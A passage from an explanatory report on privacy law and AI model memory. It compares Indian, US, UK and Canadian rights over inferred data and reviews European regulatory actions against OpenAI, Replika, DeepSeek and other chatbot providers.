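India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 also makes the duty to keep data accurate depend on how a company uses them. Under section 8(3), a company must ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them for a decision that affects the person, or to disclose them to another company that controls data. The section doesn't distinguish between data that someone supplied, data that software inferred and data that software made up.

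This seems to cover both of Anna's entries if an insurer or employer is likely to receive them. A week of low-carbohydrate recipes is a harder case. Section 8(3) refers to a decision that "affects" the person and doesn't require the effect to be significant, so she could argue that choosing her meals is enough. A provider would answer that suggesting a recipe isn't a decision about her. If the provider is right, the assistant could keep a false diagnosis for its own harmless uses, and the duty of accuracy would apply only once the assistant was likely to use the entry for something more serious.

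Indian users can ask for a summary of their data and for correction of anything "inaccurate or misleading". The word "misleading" would help a user whose entry is true but leaves out something important. However, these rights apply only where the company processes the data because the person consented or volunteered the data. A provider might refuse Anna's request on the grounds that she volunteered her question but not the diagnosis, but that would be a poor reason, since the software produced the diagnosis by processing her question.

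India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has no special category for health data and no general right to contest an automated decision. Rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of the Act's duties, so Indian users would have to wait until May 2027 to rely on them.

| Law | Does it name inferences? | Can the user see them? | Can the user correct them? | Can the user contest a decision? |
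| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's CCPA | Yes | Yes, except trade secrets | Yes, unless they are more likely than not accurate | From 2027, some decisions, through an opt-out or appeal |
| Other US state privacy laws | Usually not, though Colorado's rules do | Usually | Usually | Usually only by opting out of profiling; Minnesota allows a challenge |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | Mostly, but the file can omit risk scores | Yes, if they are in a report and worded as facts | Only by disputing the report behind it |
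| UK law | No | Yes, after a reasonable search | Yes | Yes, if the decision is significant and automated |
| Canada's federal law | No | Yes | Yes | No specific right |
| India's 2023 Act | No | In a summary, if the consent condition applies | Yes, on the same condition | No general right |

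## What regulators and courts have done so far

Authorities in Canada and several EU countries began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, but none appears to have issued a decision on accuracy that is still in force. The main European cases are mostly about how companies train their models, what they tell users and how they keep children out. None of these cases has produced an order to correct a statement that an assistant stored or inferred about its user, though a lesser-known case may have.

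### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial credit card details of paying subscribers. OpenAI notified 440 people in Italy. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's supervisory authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in the country, and OpenAI suspended access there.

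The Garante had concerns beyond the leak. The Dutch government listed four of them in an answer to parliament, published in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen: what OpenAI told people, how it checked their age, its legal basis for training, and whether the data ChatGPT processed met the accuracy principle.

*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists the nine conditions the Garante set in April for lifting the order. Most dealt with privacy notices, the legal basis for training and age checks. One required OpenAI to create a way for people to meaningfully exercise their rights to rectification and erasure. This was the closest the Garante came to addressing Anna's problem, but it required a procedure, not the correction of any particular statement.

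ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. It also told the Garante that users could report inaccurate answers and request corrections. By the following spring, however, OpenAI had told Max Schrems that it couldn't correct his date of birth.

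Stored memories were not at issue in this dispute, because ChatGPT did not have them until a year later.

### The €15 million fine and its annulment

In its final decision, dated 2 November 2024 and published that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58% of its worldwide turnover for 2023. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

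The Garante based the fine on five failings. OpenAI had reported the March 2023 leak to the Irish authority but not to the Garante. It couldn't show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. Its privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find and didn't mention the use of people's data to train models. OpenAI had no age checks before the Garante intervened. It had also run an earlier information campaign without agreeing the content with the Garante, although one of the April conditions required it to do so.

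The Garante treated accuracy separately. Chiara reports that OpenAI had taken steps such as removing some inaccurate information during training and instructing its models to refuse requests for sensitive details about people. The Garante still classified the breach of the accuracy principle as continuing on 15 February 2024, when Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. It concluded that it could no longer rule on a continuing breach and sent that file to Ireland. The fine therefore included no penalty for false statements about people.

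OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the campaign, and it suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. According to a law firm's analysis, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court examined only the first ground, that the case belonged to Ireland.

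The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024, while continuing ones went to Dublin. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main establishment in an EU country while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority unless a final decision has already been made. The EDPB had written that such questions arise "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the court took "mainly" to mean that they can also arise with completed ones. The court also objected that the Garante's approach would make authorities examine the nature of a breach before anyone knew which one was entitled to do so.

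This gives authorities a clear rule, but it also lets a company change its regulator during an investigation into its past conduct. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the leak. The DPC recognised the subsidiary 20 days after the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the proceedings. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the court made no finding about the company's intentions.

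The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum thought the findings about ChatGPT's launch were hard to dispute but questioned the size of the fine. Clearview AI, which had collected facial images on a massive scale, had been fined only €5 million more.

In March 2026 the Garante could still appeal. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment, so it is unclear whether the Garante has done so. Even a successful appeal would probably not lead to a ruling on accuracy, since the Garante had already dropped that part of the case.

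### How the one-stop-shop rule moved cases to Ireland

The rule that decided the Italian case is known as the one-stop shop. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, when a company processes data across several EU countries, the supervisory authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment leads the case. The company then deals with one regulator instead of about thirty. For many of the largest technology companies, that regulator is the DPC.

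The other authorities keep some influence. Anna can complain to the authority in her own country, which passes a cross-border complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority sends the others a draft decision, and if it won't accept their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute. In 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million after the EDPB required a much higher fine than the DPC had first proposed. A national authority can also act alone if a case affects people only in its own country, or take temporary measures in an emergency.

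None of this applied to OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, because the company had no EU establishment. Any authority could therefore investigate OpenAI, and in 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states did. The Polish case began when Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented. His complaint, like those by noyb, concerned false statements in ChatGPT's answers and not in a stored memory.

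Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another authority said its decision on OpenAI was ready for publication, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. That decision had not appeared by March 2026. The Court of Rome found that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024. It isn't clear whether Olejnik's complaint was among them, but under the rule it would have gone there if it was still pending.

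The DPC has therefore received Italy's file on accuracy and both of noyb's complaints. If it decides any of them, it will have to say how the accuracy principle applies to generated text. That would in principle give users throughout the EU one answer instead of several conflicting ones, but they have to wait for one authority, which PPC Land says has long been criticized as slow. In January 2025, for example, the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC's refusal to investigate a May 2018 complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data.

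The one-stop shop applies to supervisory authorities but not to civil courts, so Anna could sue her assistant's provider in the country where she lives, under Article 79 of the GDPR. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Snap over advertising based on chats with its My AI chatbot. It sent Snap a warning letter on 24 October 2023, as Pfitzer reports, and won in Cologne almost three years later. Snap now faces up to €250,000 for each further breach (Rijo, 2026, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*). The case was about what users typed, so the judges didn't have to consider what the chatbot might have inferred and stored.

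### Assistants from companies with no EU establishment

Any national authority can still act against a company that has no establishment in the EU. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) relied on this in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, which they submitted to Belgium's authority about Chai, an American app for creating and sharing personalised chatbots. They argued that the GDPR applied because Chai offered its service to people in Belgium, and that no lead authority was needed because Chai had no office in any EU country.

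The person who creates a chatbot on Chai can write a "memory" for it, including its attitude to the user and details that should persist between conversations. The chatbots also remembered information from earlier chats. In their complaint, Dewitte and De Ketelaere objected that the company's privacy policy mentioned neither the text people wrote to personalise a chatbot nor the content of their conversations. Their objection concerned information that users had supplied, not false conclusions that the software had drawn from it.

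Italy's Garante also acted at the national level against Luka, the American company behind Replika. In a decision of 10 April 2025, it fined the company and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. The fine was €5 million, according to PogoWasRight, a privacy news site. The EDPB's notice of the decision cites the articles on the basic principles of data protection, legal basis, transparency and data protection by design.

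The notice cites Article 5 as a whole but not Article 16, on rectification. Article 5 contains the accuracy principle and several others, so the list of articles alone doesn't show whether accuracy played a part. It is also unclear whether Luka has challenged the decision in court.

Replika would be a good subject for a regulatory decision about chatbot memory. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, it repeated details that were missing from its visible memory, and a regulator could ask its developer, Luka, why.

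In January 2025 the Garante also restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and the restriction was still in place in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes it to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. This restriction, too, was unrelated to the accuracy of statements about users.

### Belgium's order on sensitive chats

The most recent order against a chatbot company comes from Belgium's supervisory authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD). On 17 November 2026 it published a decision about an app for creating personalised chatbots, without naming the company. According to the APD's *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the complainants said the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run its chatbots.

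The authority divided the chats into two groups. For ordinary chats, it accepted that the company could rely on a legitimate interest in training its model. The company needed the chats to make answers more coherent and relevant, users could reasonably expect this, and the company had several safeguards in place. The authority applied the existing GDPR, without the new rule on AI that the Council of the EU wants to add through the Digital Omnibus.

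However, the company needed users' explicit consent to train on chats containing sensitive data, and it didn't have it. The authority counted data as sensitive if they were about someone's health, sexual orientation or religion, or made it possible to infer such things.

The company had also told users too little about how it used ordinary and sensitive chats to run the service and train its model. During the proceedings, it updated its privacy policy for ordinary data. The authority issued a reprimand and an order to comply instead of a fine, partly because of the changes the company had already made. The company must bring its training on sensitive chats into compliance and explain to users how it uses those chats. If it does not do so within four months, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches.

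Payments of €2,000 a day would take more than 20 years to reach the €15 million of the Italian fine. They could still matter to a small company, and they continue until it complies, whereas a company that has paid a fine may consider the matter closed.

Anna's question about metformin would very probably fall into the sensitive group. A provider would then need her explicit consent to train on it, even though she never mentioned having diabetes. It would be odd if the same provider could record "User has type 2 diabetes" and reuse that entry without such consent. But the Belgian case concerned training on what users had typed, so the authority did not decide whether recording and reusing an inference requires explicit consent. It also made no finding on accuracy, so its decision does not address the false entry "User works as a nurse".

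Separating sensitive chats from the rest will be difficult. If 10% of a million chats are sensitive and a filter detects 95% of them, the company would still train on 5,000 sensitive chats without consent. The filter would also have to infer diabetes from a question about metformin, which is the kind of inference that makes the chat sensitive. If the company can't separate the two groups, the *Meta* ruling suggests that the ban on using sensitive data covers both. The company might find it simpler to ask every user for explicit consent and leave out the chats of those who refuse.

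The parties have 30 days to appeal, and an appeal could well succeed. In 2025 the Market Court, which hears appeals against the Belgian authority's decisions, ruled on 25 appeals and annulled 13 decisions at least in part, according to act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*.

### Ireland's talks with technology companies

The Data Protection Commission's September 2026 report covers five years of its voluntary talks with companies about planned AI products. It describes a significant increase in these talks, partly because of generative AI, and distinguishes them from formal inquiries.

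The report's chapter of observations on AI has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation (using no more data than necessary), children and automated decisions. No heading mentions accuracy or rectification, so these evidently weren't among the main themes, though they could come up under another heading.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) described its latest talks, which were about AI agents and other "personalised intelligence tools". According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several global companies had planned to train models on data that their tools extracted from users' private messages. The DPC told them that this would break the GDPR. It was also worried that people who write to a user probably don't know that an agent can read their messages.

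The table shows what the DPC has obtained from companies since 2024. The information on Meta and X comes from the Cross-Border Data Forum.

| Date | What the company did or planned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Meta planned to train models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Meta paused for nearly a year, then went ahead with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical safeguards such as output filters |
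| August–September 2024 | X used EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok | The DPC applied to Ireland's High Court, and X agreed to stop permanently |
| December 2026 | Several unnamed companies planned to train on private messages | The companies promised not to |
| December 2026 | Companies might have used special category data, such as health data, for training | Several companies promised not to, and talks continue |

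All four promises concern training. The DPC limited its December statement to that subject and said it would continue to assess other problems with agents and personalised tools. Suppose Anna connects her email to an assistant, and her mother has written to her about metformin, a diabetes drug. The promises should keep that email out of the training data, but they don't stop the assistant from reading it and wrongly recording that Anna has diabetes.

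France's supervisory authority, CNIL (2026), includes a section on memory in its paper on AI agents, and describes memory as a way to personalise a service by keeping personal data. The paper is a discussion of the technology and not a decision about any company.

### Whether negotiation has worked

People who favour negotiation can point to its speed. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about four weeks of the Garante's emergency order, whereas the fine took another 18 months and did not survive in court. Speed matters especially for training. Developers can't yet reliably remove one person's data from a finished model, so a fine for training on private emails would come too late to undo the harm. According to act legal, the Belgian authority also used persuasion successfully in 2025, when it convinced an American company with a conversational AI app to change its privacy practices and appoint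 a permanent representative in the EU.

Some of these results took more than negotiation. The Garante had cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy before OpenAI made its changes, and the DPC had gone to court before X conceded. Companies are presumably more willing to negotiate when they think a regulator might use its powers.

The Cross-Border Data Forum accepts that such interventions have changed products for the better, but points out that only formal decisions establish precedents. Other companies and users can apply the reasoning in a published decision to their own cases. The promises of December 2026 bind at most the companies that made them, and the DPC has not published the companies' names or the wording of the promises. If an assistant reads Anna's email and writes a summary of her health, she can't tell whether a promise not to train on "private communications" also covers the summary.

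Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Across the European Economic Area, only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land. PPC Land also cites noyb's claim that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, with billions still under appeal.

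Negotiation seems to work best when a regulator can describe an unlawful plan in advance, as the DPC could with training on private messages. It is less suited to errors like Anna's, which appear after launch and differ between users. The DPC could still ask for general improvements, such as memory pages that show everything the assistant has stored, or labels that distinguish guesses from what users said. There is no public evidence that it has secured either.

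In the Belgian case, the company improved its privacy policy during the proceedings, and the authority still published an order explaining when other companies need explicit consent. This suggests that authorities can accept improvements from one company and still give guidance to the rest. A similar order on AI assistants' memory could settle whether a provider has to disclose a hidden summary, or how it must prevent a deleted inference from returning.

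The DPC would need a suitable complaint for that, or would have to open its own inquiry. The accuracy cases it has received from Italy and noyb are about generated answers. A complaint from Anna would be simpler to decide, because she could show the DPC a stored sentence, the chat that led to it and the date she asked the provider to correct it.
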